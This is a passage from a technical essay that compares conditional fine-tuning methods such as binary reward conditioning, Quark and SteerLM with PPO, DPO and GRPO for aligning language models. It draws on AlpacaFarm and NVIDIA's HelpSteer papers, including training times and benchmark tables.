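The two conditional methods came last, with binary reward conditioning 14 points below PPO. Dubois and colleagues dropped both before the human evaluation because of these results, so it is unknown how people would have judged them. Simulated and human judges ranked the methods almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but the simulation was less reliable for the margins between methods. For example, fine-tuning on preferred answers matched the starting model in simulation but fell 6 points below it with human feedback.

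Dubois and colleagues suggest that a reward model may be important, since methods that learned directly from comparisons did poorly. But DPO also learned directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, and it tied with PPO. How far each method moves the policy may explain the results better. Each preferred answer in the data is only the better of two attempts, so a model that imitated these answers perfectly would only match the starting model if it wrote two answers and a judge picked one. The flipped verdicts make even this gain smaller.

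The theory of conditioning leads to the same conclusion. Half of the answers receive the "preferred" label, so a single exact round can at most double an answer's probability. PPO and choosing among 1,024 answers can favour good answers much more strongly, and DPO can move further from the starting model even though it trains on the same pairs. Binary reward conditioning might therefore have improved with more rounds. The doubling limit explains why the gain should be small, but it doesn't explain why the model got worse.

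Quark did have many rounds. The rewards of its samples rose during training, but judges did not prefer the resulting model to the starting one. However, Dubois and colleagues had changed the method to train only on the best quantile and to discard the outputs of earlier rounds, which kept the computation in each round constant. The first change probably doesn't explain the poor result, because the best quantile alone worked better than all the quantiles in preliminary runs. Discarding the earlier outputs might have mattered more.

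PPO's lead may also be partly due to the length of its answers. They were more than twice as long as the starting model's, and both human and simulated judges preferred the longer of two answers more than 60% of the time. The test used one 7-billion-parameter model and fairly simple requests without follow-up questions, so it can't show how conditional fine-tuning would perform with the much stronger models of 2026.

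AlpacaFarm also provides rare measurements of training time for these methods on the same hardware. On a machine with eight A100 GPUs, binary reward conditioning took less than an hour, and PPO reached its best performance in less than two. DPO took less than three hours on half the machine. Expert iteration took about four hours to sample its answers and less than one to train on them. The PPO time doesn't appear to include training the reward model, but even with that added, binary reward conditioning saved perhaps a few hours on a single machine.

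### Why the methods' own papers look better

In their own papers, HIR, Quark, Chain of Hindsight and FCP all did at least as well as reinforcement learning. In all four cases, the same researchers trained both the method and the baseline, and such a baseline is easier to beat than one that someone else has tuned well. HIR's PPO baseline had barely learned anything.

The results conflict most directly on training with one label per output. In Liu and colleagues' test on summaries, this seemed to do about as well as RLHF, but in AlpacaFarm the same basic method was far behind PPO, even though the models were of similar size. One possible reason is that AlpacaFarm's PPO baseline was stronger. Dubois and colleagues found that starting the value network from the reward model worked much better than starting it from the supervised model, and that standard code for scaling the advantages made training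 unstable with small batches. They had a reason to tune PPO carefully, since their implementation was one of the paper's contributions, and they had no conditional method of their own to promote.

The task may also matter. Toxicity is a narrow quality that a classifier can score, and good summaries of Reddit posts resemble one another. AlpacaFarm's instructions range from explaining the Great Depression to turning a famous speech into a rap song, and a single "preferred" token carries little information about what makes a good answer to each. For general assistants, I would give AlpacaFarm more weight than the inventors' own tests, but I would give it less for narrow tasks such as reducing toxicity, which it didn't cover. Reasoning is a separate case because its answers can usually be checked, and FCP's reasoning test did not include GRPO with an exact check.

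### What developers adopted

NVIDIA did more than any other large developer to put conditional fine-tuning into practice. In 2023, *HelpSteer* used SteerLM as its main method. In May 2024, *NeMo-Aligner* presented the company's software toolkit for this kind of training, which offered SteerLM as one of several options, including DPO.

In June 2024, *HelpSteer2* compared the methods on Llama 3 70B, and each came first on something:

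| Benchmark | What it tests | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Conversations with a follow-up question | SteerLM |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common misconceptions | DPO |
| Arena Hard | Difficult requests from real users | DPO |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Single instructions, with a correction for length | PPO |

This is a much better result for conditioning than AlpacaFarm's, and suggests that a well-developed conditional method can compete with DPO and PPO on a large model. But the revised SteerLM relied on ten sampled responses to each prompt, scored by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. *HelpSteer2* attributes the method's success on MT-Bench to these responses, which were mostly similar, with small differences that affected their scores.

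Four months later, NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) tested a new reward model and dataset with DPO, PPO and REINFORCE, which it called "three popular alignment algorithms", but not with SteerLM. REINFORCE is an older policy gradient method without a value network. In the paper's version, the policy generates four responses to each prompt, and training compares each response's reward with the average of the other three, much as GRPO does.

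Leaving out SteerLM makes sense for a developer that already has a good reward model, because it can use the reward directly in REINFORCE or GRPO, without a value network or choosing ratings for every prompt later. SteerLM's adjustable ratings may also matter little if the developer wants one good default assistant. However, SteerLM's omission from one paper doesn't prove that NVIDIA had given up on it.

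Reasoning models went the same way, using GRPO and automatic checks. DeepSeek's R1 recipe also included a round of fine-tuning on filtered outputs from a partly trained model. So supervised training on a model's own outputs did become common practice, but without the failures and their labels. Conditioning has been used in industry more recently by Physical Intelligence, which conditions its robot models on advantage labels, but these labels require a value network, which language model developers had removed.
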